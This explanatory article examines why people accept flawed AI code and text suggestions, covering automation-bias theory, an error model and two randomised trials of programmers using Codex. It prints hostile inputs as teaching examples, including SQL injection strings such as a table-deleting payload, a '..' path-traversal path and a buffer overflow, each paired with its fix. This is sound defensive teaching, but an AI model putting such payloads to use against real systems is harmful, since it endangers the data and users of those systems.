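# Accepting flawed code and text suggestions from generative AI assistants

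## What counts as accepting a flawed suggestion

Generative AI assistants propose code or text. Each runs on a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of writing and source code how to produce more of it. GitHub Copilot completes lines for programmers as they type, ChatGPT answers typed questions, and other assistants draft emails, correct essays or change many files of a software project at once. A suggestion is anything an assistant proposes for use, from half a line of code to a finished letter, and a person normally decides what to do with it.

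A flawed suggestion has an error that would matter if someone used it: a false statement, a bug, or a vulnerability, which is a flaw in code that an attacker could exploit. A person makes a commission error when they act on wrong output from an automated aid and make a mistake as a result.

In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied what people do when a usually reliable cockpit computer gives a bad instruction. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, distinguishes two errors. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, uses its title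 phrase for both errors and attributes them to people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

That original definition faults the person for not checking. This is hard to apply to assistants, because a researcher who finds a bug in a finished program rarely knows whether the programmer looked for it, and the programmer has no panel of accurate gauges to consult. The wider definition, acting on wrong output and erring as a result, works better and leaves the cause open. Automation bias is one possible cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, treats it as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount whatever contradicts it. A careful person without that tendency can still make a commission error if the flaw is hard enough to see.

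### The forms a suggestion takes

How a person accepts a suggestion depends on the tool. An inline completion appears at the cursor without the programmer asking for it. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, Copilot shows it as dimmed text ahead of what the programmer is typing. In JetBrains editors, the programmer presses Tab to accept it and Esc to dismiss it. Copilot also suggests edits to existing code, and GitHub says Copilot predicts where the programmer will want to make the next change and what the change should be. Prose editing tools work in much the same way, marking a phrase and offering a replacement.

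A chat assistant answers a typed request in a separate panel, and the user copies from it. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave programmers such a panel, running on OpenAI's early Codex model, and logged an answer as accepted when someone copied it into the main editor. A drafted message, such as a reply to a customer or a patient, is already in the reply box, so the user only has to press send to accept it.

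Coding agents complicate the definition of acceptance further. An agent edits files and runs commands itself, then leaves the user to approve or review the result, usually as a diff, a display that marks removed lines in red and added lines in green. VS Code's tutorial *Reviewing and controlling agent changes* gives the example of an agent that makes ten changes to a file, nine correct and one wrong; the user can keep the nine and undo the tenth. Any rate a study reports will depend on whether it counts that as one suggestion or ten. Changes that an agent makes through terminal commands do not appear in the review list, according to VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, so the user has to look for them separately. In some sessions the agent saves its edits directly to the working folder, so VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* places the user's review later, before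 the changes are merged into the main code. GitHub (2026) announced a chat command, also called "yolo", that turns on automatic approval everywhere, so the user no longer approves individual actions.

A person accepts a flawed suggestion when the flaw remains in their finished work. This can happen through anything from a deliberate copy-and-paste to doing nothing at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked through an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct the wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort. Inserting a suggestion with a keystroke or a paste is not enough to count as accepting its flaw, because people often take a suggestion in order to repair it.

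### A query that passes its test

A small constructed example shows how a flaw can survive an honest check. A programmer building a note-keeping website asks an assistant for a function that finds a user's notes by title. The assistant proposes this, in the language Python:

```python
def find_notes(db, user, title):
    query = ("SELECT * FROM notes WHERE owner = '" + user
             + "' AND title = '" + title + "'")
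    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The function joins the user's name and the title into a command in SQL, a language for querying databases. The programmer writes a test that stores a note titled "Shopping" for Ana and another for Ben, searches as Ana, and checks that only Ana's note comes back. The test passes, and the programmer accepts the code.

Now Ana types `x' OR 'a'='a` into the search box. The database receives this:

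```sql
SELECT * FROM notes WHERE owner = 'ana' AND title = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

The quotation mark after the x ends the title early, and the rest of what Ana typed becomes part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition is true for every row, and Ana gets everyone's notes. If she types `x'; DELETE FROM notes; --` instead, a server that accepts several commands at once will run the search and then empty the table. Both attacks are examples of SQL injection, and they are adapted from one in MITRE's *CWE-89*, the entry for this weakness in a public catalogue of software flaws. *CWE-89* also notes that some database servers, including Oracle's, reject the batch of commands in the second attack.

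The usual remedy is a parameterised query, the first defence listed in OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a group that works on software security. The program fixes the command first and passes the values in separately, so the database never reads a value as a command:

```python
def find_notes(db, user, title):
    query = "SELECT * FROM notes WHERE owner = ? AND title = ?"
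    return db.execute(query, (user, title)).fetchall()
```

Both versions pass the programmer's test. Functional correctness means that code does what the task asks, and people usually check it with tests like this one. Security concerns how code handles malicious input; *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) describes it in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability under attack. The unsafe function is functionally correct on every title without a quotation mark. Testing it with a note called "Mum's recipes" would have exposed the flaw, because the apostrophe breaks the query and produces an error. MITRE describes the same problem with the surname O'Reilly.

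Many vulnerabilities come with no such hint. In an example from *DualGauge* (2025), a benchmark that tests generated code for function and security together, a safe and an unsafe program return the same empty result even under attack, but the unsafe one opens the forbidden file before failing. Automated security scanners also miss vulnerabilities. In *A.S.E* (2025), another benchmark, the model DeepSeek-V3 wrote a title search that joined the keyword directly into the query, much like the function above. The code passed the scan but was still open to injection.

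Models newer than DeepSeek-V3, which dates from 2024, still write code that passes tests and fails under attack. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), Kimi-2.6 wrote three programs for reassembling message fragments. All three passed the full public test suite, but 22 of the 25 attacks with a clear outcome succeeded against them. The programs did not handle overlapping fragments, although the notes given to the model listed the rule for them. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites BaxBench, a benchmark covering a wider set of models, in which attacks succeeded against around half of the programs that worked correctly. Passing tests is therefore weak grounds for accepting code that will receive input from strangers.

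### Relying too much and too little

Accepting the unsafe function is overreliance, which means accepting a wrong suggestion. Underreliance means rejecting a correct suggestion or changing it needlessly. A programmer who rejects the parameterised version and joins the strings by hand has underrelied, and the resulting code has the same vulnerability as the unsafe function.

Acceptance and overreliance both describe what people do, not how they feel. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress this in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, and their example is a programmer who accepts generated code with vulnerabilities in it. They also count delegating work that one ought not to delegate, which is harder to score. Trust is separate, because someone can distrust an assistant and still use its answer to meet a deadline. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From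 Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured overreliance or underreliance by behaviour and found that researchers had not settled on common measures. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so the results may not apply to professional programmers or doctors.

One measure, much stricter than the others, counts only cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to the aid's wrong answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, credits it to a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues. The measure isolates the aid's influence but requires a recorded initial judgement. A pathologist can give one before seeing the computer's estimate, but a programmer usually hasn't formed one when suggested code appears halfway through a line.

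Copying an AI suggestion is not by itself overreliance. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people write about a short story and measured how far their wording, structure and tone drifted towards an AI suggestion. They call this drift "adoption". They had checked the suggestions for accuracy beforehand, so there were no planted errors to accept. Adoption may be a concern for other reasons, but it cannot show how often people accept errors.

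### The acceptance rate and the net effect

Studies of flawed suggestions report two quantities that readers easily confuse. The acceptance rate for flawed suggestions is the share of the flawed suggestions people saw that they used without removing the flaw. The acceptance rates that software companies publish usually cover all suggestions, good and bad. The net effect is the error rate of people with the assistant minus the baseline error rate, which is the error rate of comparable people without it. A positive net effect means that people with the assistant made more errors.

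A high acceptance rate does not imply a positive net effect. Suppose 100 programmers write the note search alone, and 36 of them write the unsafe version, which joins the strings. Another 100 have an assistant, which offers the unsafe version to 20 of them and the safe version to 80. Of the 20, 18 accept the unsafe code and two fix it, while the other 80 all use the safe code. The acceptance rate for flawed suggestions is 90%, yet the assisted group writes 18 unsafe functions against 36, a net effect of minus 18 percentage points. If the assistant had offered the unsafe version to 40 people and 36 had accepted it, the acceptance rate would still be 90% but the net effect would be zero. With 60 offers and 54 acceptances, it would be plus 18. Programmers accept flawed suggestions at the same rate in all three cases, but the net effect also depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how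 well people do alone.

In an experiment by Skitka, 80 undergraduates did a simulated flying task, steering with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map for events that called for a button press. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and gave directives on how to respond. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were. The aid gave a wrong directive on six of the 100 events, and on average the students followed 3.92 of the six, an acceptance rate of about 65%. Over the whole session, though, they responded correctly to an average of 88.67 events, compared with 83.68 for students without the aid, because the good directives on ordinary events helped more than the wrong ones hurt.

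The aid made students perform much worse on the six events where its directives were wrong. Skitka's subtotals imply that the unaided students got almost all of these events right. The same data therefore show a favourable net effect over the whole session and a very unfavourable one on these six events, so a study that reports only one of these figures can mislead readers.

Flawed suggestions can do net harm even at a low acceptance rate if people working alone would almost never make the same error. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six non-existent cases generated by a language model. A lawyer working from a law library may misread a case but is unlikely to invent six, so the baseline for such an error is close to zero and nearly every acceptance adds to the total number of errors.

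Different kinds of evidence address different parts of this question. Theories of attention and effort explain why people might let errors through, and predict when. Randomised trials that give an assistant to only one group can measure its net effect, and such trials of programmers have reached opposite conclusions about security. Experiments in which researchers deliberately plant flaws in suggestions measure the acceptance rate well because the researchers know the right response. They measure the net effect only if some participants work unaided, and even then only for the mix of good and bad suggestions that the researchers chose. Tests of models without users show how often suggestions are flawed. Records of real use show what people kept or sent, but usually not which suggestions were wrong or what the same people would have done alone. Surveys and interviews collect people's reported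 habits and beliefs about checking, which may not match their behaviour. Incidents prove that flawed suggestions get through and sometimes do harm, but they cannot provide a rate because nobody counts the errors that people catch.

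## Theories of why people let errors through

Someone who accepts a flawed suggestion either did not check it or checked it and missed the flaw. There are four proposed explanations, which focus on the effort of checking, the limits of attention, the persuasive effect of fluent writing, and people's knowledge of their own abilities. These explanations overlap, and much of the research behind them used simpler aids than today's assistants.

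### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice that people may make without noticing. A person can do the task alone, verify the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked. Accepting it takes no effort, but the answer is sometimes wrong. Anything that makes checking easier, or a right answer more valuable, should therefore reduce overreliance.

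In one study, 731 crowdworkers had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. When people saw only the suggested exit, they accepted more wrong suggestions in 25-by-25 mazes than in 10-by-10 ones. In the largest mazes, 50 by 50, they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Making the AI's mistakes obvious reduced this the most. One version drew the AI's path and turned it blue from the point where it went through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit.

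Mazes suit the theory that people check when it seems worth the effort unusually well, because anyone who traces a wrong path will find the wall it crosses. Checking code is less worthwhile because a programmer can read a function carefully and still miss the flaw. Suppose a check takes ten minutes, one suggestion in ten is flawed, and a check catches half of the flaws. The programmer then spends an average of 200 minutes checking for every flaw caught. That is too long if a flaw takes an hour to fix later, but worthwhile if the flaw would expose customers' records. In the second case, however, much of the harm would fall on the customers, while the programmer decides whether to check.

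*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a formal model of a worker who chooses how much to delegate to an AI and how carefully to check its output. Access to the AI never makes the worker worse off by their own reckoning, since they can always ignore it. But if the AI succeeds less often than the worker would, and the worker delegates without checking, fewer tasks may come out right. The worker has given up some accuracy to save effort, which an employer who sees only the results may not want.

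### Attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies of automation bias and of complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system too little. Complacency appeared when people were doing several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for their attention. It affected both experts and novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias depends on similar attentional processes, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

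On this account, a person who has good reason to check, and means to, can still let an error through because they are thinking about something else. Inline completions seem likely to cause this, since they arrive while the programmer is in the middle of a line and thinking about the rest of the function. The finding about instructions can be reconciled with the maze experiments, where money did change behaviour, because an instruction to be careful does not reduce a person's workload, and the crowdworkers had only one maze to think about at a time.

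How closely people watch an aid should also depend on whether they have seen it fail. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with a consistently accurate chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%. The questions were hard enough that students who answered them without help averaged 47%, about as well as guessing between the two options. Participants therefore had little knowledge of their own to help them recognize the chatbot's errors.

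Programmers quickly find out when code they accepted crashes, but a vulnerability can go unnoticed for years. If people stay watchful because of feedback, experience with an assistant should make programmers warier of crashes than of security holes.

### Fluency

People tend to take ease of reading as a sign of truth. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) describes this as a habit that worked when good prose was hard to produce but fails now that a language model can write smoothly even when it is wrong. In its experiment, 81 participants gave fluent fabrications an average score of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This result fits the theory, but readers who knew nothing about the subject might have done no better with clumsy text.

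Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) offer stronger evidence in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, because they deliberately varied how answers were presented. Participants read a model's answer with an explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. The models tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) are old, and newer models may produce different explanations. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators recognised fewer errors as chatbot answers became more plausible and fluent, though plausible errors are harder to spot however well they are written.

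Welzel and Vincent connect this to "mental proofs", the signs readers use to infer that a writer has understood something and means it. A clear structure and a steady tone used to be decent evidence of thought, but a model can now produce both without it. In code, the counterparts would be sensible names and a conventional layout, and the unsafe note search in the previous section is as neat as the safe one.

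A longer explanation gives the reader more to check the answer against, but it also makes the answer look more authoritative. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, distinguishes cues that make an answer easier to check from cues that only make it look more authoritative. This distinction matters for the experiments on presentation described later.

### Self-monitoring

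Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, compare using these tools to managing a team. A manager has to decide what to delegate, say clearly what they want, and judge the work that comes back. These tasks require metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. To judge an assistant's output, users need to know how good their own judgement is.

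Reviewers' confidence in their own judgments can be wrong in two ways. It can be too high or too low overall, which is a failure of calibration, or it can fail to distinguish their correct judgments from their mistaken ones, which is a failure of resolution. A programmer who expects to catch 90% of bugs, and does, is well calibrated. But if they feel equally sure about every function they read, their confidence doesn't help them decide which ones to read again.

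Tankelevitch and colleagues draw on a study of chess players with an AI adviser, in which the players' self-confidence, but not their confidence in the AI, predicted how much they relied on its advice. They also cite Ackerman's finding that the longer people spend on a problem, the less sure they need to be of an answer to settle for it, even when they can answer "I don't know". If the same is true of checking, people will hold a long suggestion to a lower standard than a short one. In 2023, though, nobody had measured and manipulated users' self-confidence with generative tools, and observations of programmers were mixed. Some less experienced programmers relied on GitHub Copilot before attempting tasks themselves, but another study of novices learning to program found no overreliance.

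*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) proposes that as people rely more on AI over time, they stay confident in their solutions even though, on complex problems, they become less accurate and less confident that they can verify those solutions.

### Why generated code and prose are hard to check

A traditional decision aid makes one recommendation, such as a diagnosis or an exit from a maze. The user can compare it with their own answer, and if there are only two options, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) points out, however, that students writing with an assistant get no discrete recommendation to accept or reject, and no simple signal of whether the text is correct. A student might keep one paragraph, rewrite another and pick up a false claim from a third.

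Longer output is more likely to contain an error and takes more work to check. If each of the 40 statements in a draft independently has a 99% chance of being right, there is a one-in-three chance that the draft has at least one error, and the reader has to go through all 40 to find it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) name fast, high-volume output as a reason people rely too much on these models, because it takes more effort to verify and users mistake length for accuracy. Tankelevitch and colleagues reviewed research in which some programmers preferred to rewrite all the generated code themselves rather than review and repair it in depth.

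The flaw in a long piece of code may be a single line. It may also be a missing line, such as a check on whether the user is allowed to see a file, which leaves nothing on the screen to notice. Running the code is much quicker than reading it and exposes many bugs, but it can miss a vulnerability, as with the note search. A programmer who spots the flaw can still get the repair wrong.

### The error equation

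All four accounts concern the chance that a flaw gets past the user. Whether people make more errors with an assistant than without one depends on several other quantities too:

- *s* is the share of tasks on which the person uses a suggestion.
- *q* is the chance that a suggestion they use is flawed.
- *m* is the chance that the flaw survives their check and any repair.
- *i* is the chance that they spoil a sound suggestion.
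- *h* is the baseline error rate.
- *h′* is the error rate on tasks that people do by hand while they have the assistant available.

On tasks where the person uses a suggestion, flawed suggestions lead to errors at the rate *qm*, and sound ones that the user spoils add (1 − *q*)*i*. These tasks make up a share *s* of the total. The remaining share, 1 − *s*, has the error rate *h′*. So the error rate with the assistant is:

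*s*[*qm* + (1 − *q*)*i*] + (1 − *s*)*h′*

The net effect is this figure minus *h*. If people use a suggestion on every task and never spoil a sound one, then *s* = 1 and *i* = 0, so the error rate is *qm* and the assistant adds errors only if *qm* is greater than *h*.

In an invented example, 40% of suggestions are flawed and people let 80% of the flaws through, so their error rate with the assistant, *qm*, is 0.40 × 0.80, or 32%. The assistant raises the error rate by 12 percentage points for people who would make the error 20% of the time alone, and lowers it by 18 points for people who would make it half the time. The more accurate group would have to catch more than half of the flaws to benefit. The less accurate group would benefit even if they checked nothing, because their error rate would then be 40%.

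Rejecting flawed suggestions outright also helps. Suppose the better group sees 100 suggestions, 40 of them flawed, and rejects 20 of the flawed ones. They use the other 80, so *s* is 0.80 and *q* falls to 0.25. If *m* is still 0.80, 16 flaws survive. If they also make errors on 20% of the 20 tasks they now do by hand, that adds four errors, for a total of 20 in 100 tasks, the same as without the assistant. They accept 16 of the 40 flawed suggestions, or 40%, which is half of *m*.

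Suspicion also makes people raise more false alarms about sound suggestions. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models checking as detecting a signal in noise, and holds the false-alarm rate fixed because someone who rejected everything would catch every error. In the invented case, suppose a warning makes people check harder, so that the share of flaws they miss, *m*, falls from 0.80 to 0.60, but they now spoil 15% of the sound suggestions. Their error rate rises slightly, from 0.32 to 0.33. To miss fewer flaws without raising more false alarms, people need better evidence, which in this model comes from skill, more inspection or an automated checker.

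In practice, *h′* can be higher than *h* simply because people give the assistant the easy tasks and keep the hard ones. *m* also differs between kinds of error. A programmer who relies on tests may let through few bugs but nearly every vulnerability, so the same assistant could reduce bugs and increase vulnerabilities.

### Predictions

If people let errors through because checking seems like too much effort for the benefit, they should accept fewer flawed suggestions when checking gets quicker or when they have more to lose. They should still accept many security vulnerabilities, which take effort to look for and mostly hurt someone else. If the cause is limited attention, more flaws should get through when people are juggling tasks, and telling them to be careful should help little. Experts should also miss flaws for this reason.

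To test the fluency account, researchers would need to present the same flaw in polished and unpolished form and see whether more people accept the polished one. Under this account, if better models are right more often but also more convincing when wrong, *q* will fall while *m* rises, and errors will fall by less than the improvement in the models would suggest.

Even among equally skilled people, those who monitor themselves well enough to know which code they cannot judge should accept fewer flaws than those who feel sure of everything.

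According to the equation, two trials can reach opposite conclusions because one used harder tasks or a better model, even if participants in both checked equally carefully.

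## The first two trials of programmers with and without an AI assistant

By 2022, researchers had tested Copilot on its own and found that about 40% of its suggestions in security-sensitive situations were vulnerable. But programmers can reject or repair a bad suggestion, so teams at Stanford and New York University each ran a randomised trial comparing code people wrote with and without an assistant. Both trials used OpenAI's early Codex models. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) pointed out that OpenAI withdrew these models in March 2023 and had never offered them for download. Other researchers therefore cannot easily repeat either trial on the original model.

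### Five security tasks at Stanford

Perry and colleagues recruited 54 people, mostly students at two large American universities, with some professional programmers from four companies. Some failed a screening question or quit, which left 47. Each person had a two-in-three chance of being randomly assigned the assistant. In the end, 33 had it and 14 were in the control group without it.

Everyone wrote and ran code in the same desktop program, had up to two hours and could search the web. The assisted group also had the chat panel, which ran on the model codex-davinci-002. They could change the model's temperature, a setting that controls how varied its output is. The instructions described the problems as security-related, so both groups had reason to think about attackers.

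The researchers dropped one of the six tasks because its wording was too vague. Two of the researchers graded the answers to the other five by hand for correctness and security.

| Task | Language | Secure, assisted | Secure, control | Could not be graded, assisted | Could not be graded, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a string | Python | 21% | 43% | 12% | 14% |
| Sign a message with a key | Python | 3% | 21% | 36% | 14% |
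| Open files in one directory only | Python | 12% | 29% | 3% | 14% |
| Add a row to a SQL table | JavaScript | 36% | 50% | 27% | 28% |
| Write a number with commas | C | 21% | 14% | 15% | 14% |

The graders could not assess answers that were blank, did not run without major changes, or relied on a library nobody could identify. All the remaining answers had security flaws, some worse than others. The control group had 14 people, so each one counts for seven percentage points. The 3% and 21% for signing were one person out of 33 and three out of 14.

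The harm was clearest in the encryption task. About half of the assisted group submitted an answer in the worst security category, compared with two of the 14 controls, and many of these answers used trivial ciphers such as swapping one letter for another. Experience did not always help. One participant who had programmed for 48 years and taken a class in computer security received code that used a sound cipher but did not return the authentication tag, a short value that lets the recipient detect tampering. The participant assumed the tag was unnecessary because the code left it out.

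The signing results are harder to interpret. The assistant's code tended to use libraries with an unsafe source of random numbers, even when the library's own documentation warned about it. A participant with 44 years of experience received such code with a line missing, worked out from the error message which library to import, and submitted the answer after it passed a few tests the participant had written. Ordinary tests of a signature would not reveal weak random numbers. But the two groups submitted signing functions with a known weakness at nearly the same rate, 61% with the assistant and 64% without it. The assisted group had fewer secure answers (3%, against 21% in the control group) because more of its answers could not be graded, so this difference does not show that the assistant led more people to submit vulnerable signing code.

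For the SQL task, 36% of the assisted group wrote code that was open to injection, the same flaw as in the note search at the start. Perry and colleagues give the control group's figure as 7% (one person) in their text, but their results table implies 21% (three people), and only the table's figure makes the control group's answers add up to 100%. They report a p-value of 0.041, meaning that if the assistant made no difference, a gap this large would turn up by chance about 4% of the time. Researchers usually call anything below 0.05 statistically significant. That p-value fits the 7% figure. With 21%, the same test gives about 0.3, which is no real evidence of a difference.

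The C task took people 31 minutes on average, more than twice as long as any other task. The assistant often answered in JavaScript or Go instead of C, and nobody copied its output directly. One participant got C code by adding "function in c" to the request. The code passed their tests, although it reserved too little space for the text. The assisted group made significantly more integer overflow mistakes, in which a number is too large for the space the program gives it, but the two groups differed little in overall security, and the researchers called the result inconclusive.

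The team used a regression across all five tasks to estimate how the assistant changed the odds of a secure answer, adjusting for security classes, student status and years of programming. The assisted group's odds were about half those of the control group, with a p-value of 0.056. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from 0.28 to 1.02 times the control group's odds, so the true effect could be a large harm or practically nothing. When the tasks were analyzed separately, only encryption had a p-value below 0.05, and its value of 0.018 did not meet the stricter threshold the team had set to account for running several tests. The abstract's claim that assisted participants wrote "significantly less secure code" is stronger than these regressions support.

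### A check that a path begins with "/safedir"

The directory task asked for a Python function that opens a file at a given path but refuses any file outside a directory called "/safedir". One participant, a graduate student who had programmed for 12 years, first asked the assistant for a function that opens a file. They then added that it should not open files outside "/safedir". The assistant provided a function that worked like this one, and the participant accepted and used it:

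```python
def open_file(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
```

The function opens `/safedir/report.txt` and refuses `/etc/passwd`, so it would pass the two tests that most people would think of first. But it checks only the text of the path, while the operating system also follows `..`, which means "go up one directory". The function accepts `/safedir/../etc/passwd` because it begins with `/safedir`, and the operating system then opens `/etc/passwd`. MITRE's *CWE-22*, the catalogue entry for this weakness, includes an example with almost the same check, in which an attacker uses `..` to delete a file outside the permitted directory.

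A symbolic link, a file that points to another location, also gets around the check, because a link inside "/safedir" can lead anywhere on the machine. A neighbouring directory called "/safedir-old" gets around it too, because its name starts with "/safedir".

The remedy is to work out where the path really leads and then check that location:

```python
import os

def open_file(path):
    real = os.path.realpath(path)
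    if os.path.commonpath([real, "/safedir"]) != "/safedir":
        return None
    return open(real)
```

Here `realpath` follows every `..` and every link to find the file's true location, and `commonpath` compares whole directory names, so "/safedir-old" no longer matches.

This participant had explicitly asked for the restriction, so they had security in mind, but they may not have known what a proper check looks like. Participants who solved the task securely tended either to know already that they had to resolve the path or to learn it from a web search. Perry and colleagues suspected that people with the assistant searched less.

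The researchers also watched the screen recordings to trace the source of each mistake. In the assisted group, 73% of people mishandled symbolic links in a way that involved the assistant, and 15% did so without its involvement. But half of the control group's answers to this task were also insecure, so some assisted participants would probably have made a similar mistake on their own.

### Confidence, copying and editing

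After each task, participants rated how far they agreed that they had solved it securely. On every task, the assisted group gave higher ratings on average than the control group. Among participants who had written insecure code, those who had used the assistant were also more confident. On the encryption task, they gave an average rating of about 3.5, compared with 2.0 for the controls in that group.

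Assisted participants who gave secure answers trusted the assistant less than those who gave insecure ones. On the directory task, their average trust ratings were 1.5 and 4.0 respectively, but only four assisted participants solved that task securely. The trial also does not show whether distrust made them check more carefully or whether they knew enough both to distrust the assistant and to write safe code.

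The team also counted how many of the assistant's outputs people copied into the editor. On the SQL task, participants without security experience copied 25% of outputs, and those with experience copied 7%. The figures were 22% and 9% for encryption, but the rates hardly differed on the signing and directory tasks. These percentages look low partly because people made an average of 4.6 requests per task and might use only the last answer. They also cover both good and bad outputs, so they don't show how often people accepted flawed suggestions.

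Perry and colleagues then measured how much each final answer differed from the assistant's closest output. They found that 87% of secure answers required significant edits, while insecure answers ranged from near-copies to heavily changed code. Some people may have had to repair the assistant's code to make it safe. Others may have ignored the assistant and written the whole function themselves, which would also count as a large edit under this measure.

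Some people fed the assistant's output back to it as the next request, which risks carrying a flaw forward. A third of all requests closely matched the previous output, but this was much less common among requests that led to secure answers. Only 1% of requests mentioned security or safety. Of the people who left the temperature setting at its default, 70% gave insecure answers on encryption, compared with 20% of those who changed it. However, people who experiment with settings may just be more careful programmers.

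The researchers concluded that access to the assistant led people to write less secure code and to be more confident in it. Because they assigned people at random, the comparison provides evidence about cause and effect, but the control group had only 14 people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The tasks were short exercises chosen because they invite well-known security mistakes, and the researchers acknowledged that students working under a time limit differ from professionals whose jobs depend on the result.

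### A shopping list in C

The New York trial gave students a single longer project. Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, recruited from two university courses and an informal student chat group. All 105 people who signed up were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant, but only 58 completed code for analysis, 29 in each group. These two groups could therefore have differed if the assistant affected who stayed to the end.

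The assistant offered inline completions like Copilot's, from a model called code-cushman-001, whenever a student stopped typing for three-quarters of a second. The researchers chose this model for its speed. Perry and colleagues describe it as less powerful than the one they used themselves.

Students had two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list, such as adding an item, swapping two items, and saving the list to a file. The program had to store the items as a linked list, in which each item holds the memory address of the next. C programmers must manage those addresses by hand, and mistakes can crash the program or leave it open to attack. The researchers made such mistakes more likely by numbering the items from one, although C programmers normally count from zero, and by making the functions pass results through memory addresses. They supplied some basic tests and allowed students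 to search the web but not to get help from other people.

The assisted students wrote more code, 281 lines on average compared with 248, and passed slightly more of the tests. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Three of the researchers looked for security bugs by reading every submission together, one function at a time, without knowing which group it came from. This took 22 hours, or 66 person-hours. The researchers had first considered automated tools, but programs that scan source code raised too many false alarms and missed too many real bugs. Fuzzing, which runs a program on random input until something breaks, stopped at the first crash and hid any bugs further on. The three readers recorded 67 kinds of bug and counted one as severe if it was on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. Because they read everything together, there is no independent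 second reading to show how often they might have disagreed.

### A function that writes past its buffer

One of the 11 functions turns a list item into a line of text, such as "2 * milk @ $1.50 ea". A second-year undergraduate in the assisted group, who had written C before, handed in the assistant's suggestion for this function exactly as it came. It worked in much the same way as this simplified version:

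```c
int list_item_to_string(node *head, char *str) {
    sprintf(str, "%d * %s @ $%.2f ea",
            head->quantity, head->item_name, head->price);
    return EXIT_SUCCESS;
}
```

The code that calls this function sets aside a block of memory, called a buffer, and passes its address as `str`. `sprintf` writes the finished text to the buffer, however long the text is. A constant near the top of the students' file set the maximum length at 100 characters. If a user enters an item name 300 characters long, the function fills the buffer and then overwrites whatever is next to it in memory. This might only crash the program, but an attacker who chooses the name carefully may be able to change how the program behaves.

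The safe version uses `snprintf`, which takes a limit and stops there:

```c
snprintf(str, MAX_ITEM_PRINT_LEN, "%d * %s @ $%.2f ea",
         head->quantity, head->item_name, head->price);
```

The student's function passed the basic tests, which used ordinary names. The auditors found two more weaknesses in it, one of them severe, because it did not check for missing addresses.

Students without the assistant made this mistake almost as often as students with it. Among versions of this function that passed the basic tests, the auditors counted 20 out-of-bounds writes in the assisted group's 20 versions and 12 in the control group's 13. The control group's rate was already so high that an assistant could not have raised it much.

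### How a non-inferiority test works

Sandoval and colleagues wanted to know whether the assistant made security worse by more than a tolerable amount. An ordinary significance test assumes that the two groups are the same and checks whether the data are inconsistent with that assumption. If the data are consistent with it, the groups may be alike, or the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. Axelsson (2025) explains in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* that this uncertainty remains however large the trial is.

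A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a certain margin. The new treatment passes only if the data contradict this. In practice, even the worst value in the plausible range for the difference has to fall within the margin.

Suppose the control group averages 10 severe bugs per 100 lines and the margin is 10%, so the assisted group's true average must be below 11. If the assisted group averages 9 in the trial, and the data are consistent with a true average as high as 10.5, the assistant passes. In a smaller trial with the same result, the data might be consistent with a true average as high as 12. The assistant would then fail, even though its users averaged fewer severe bugs than the control group.

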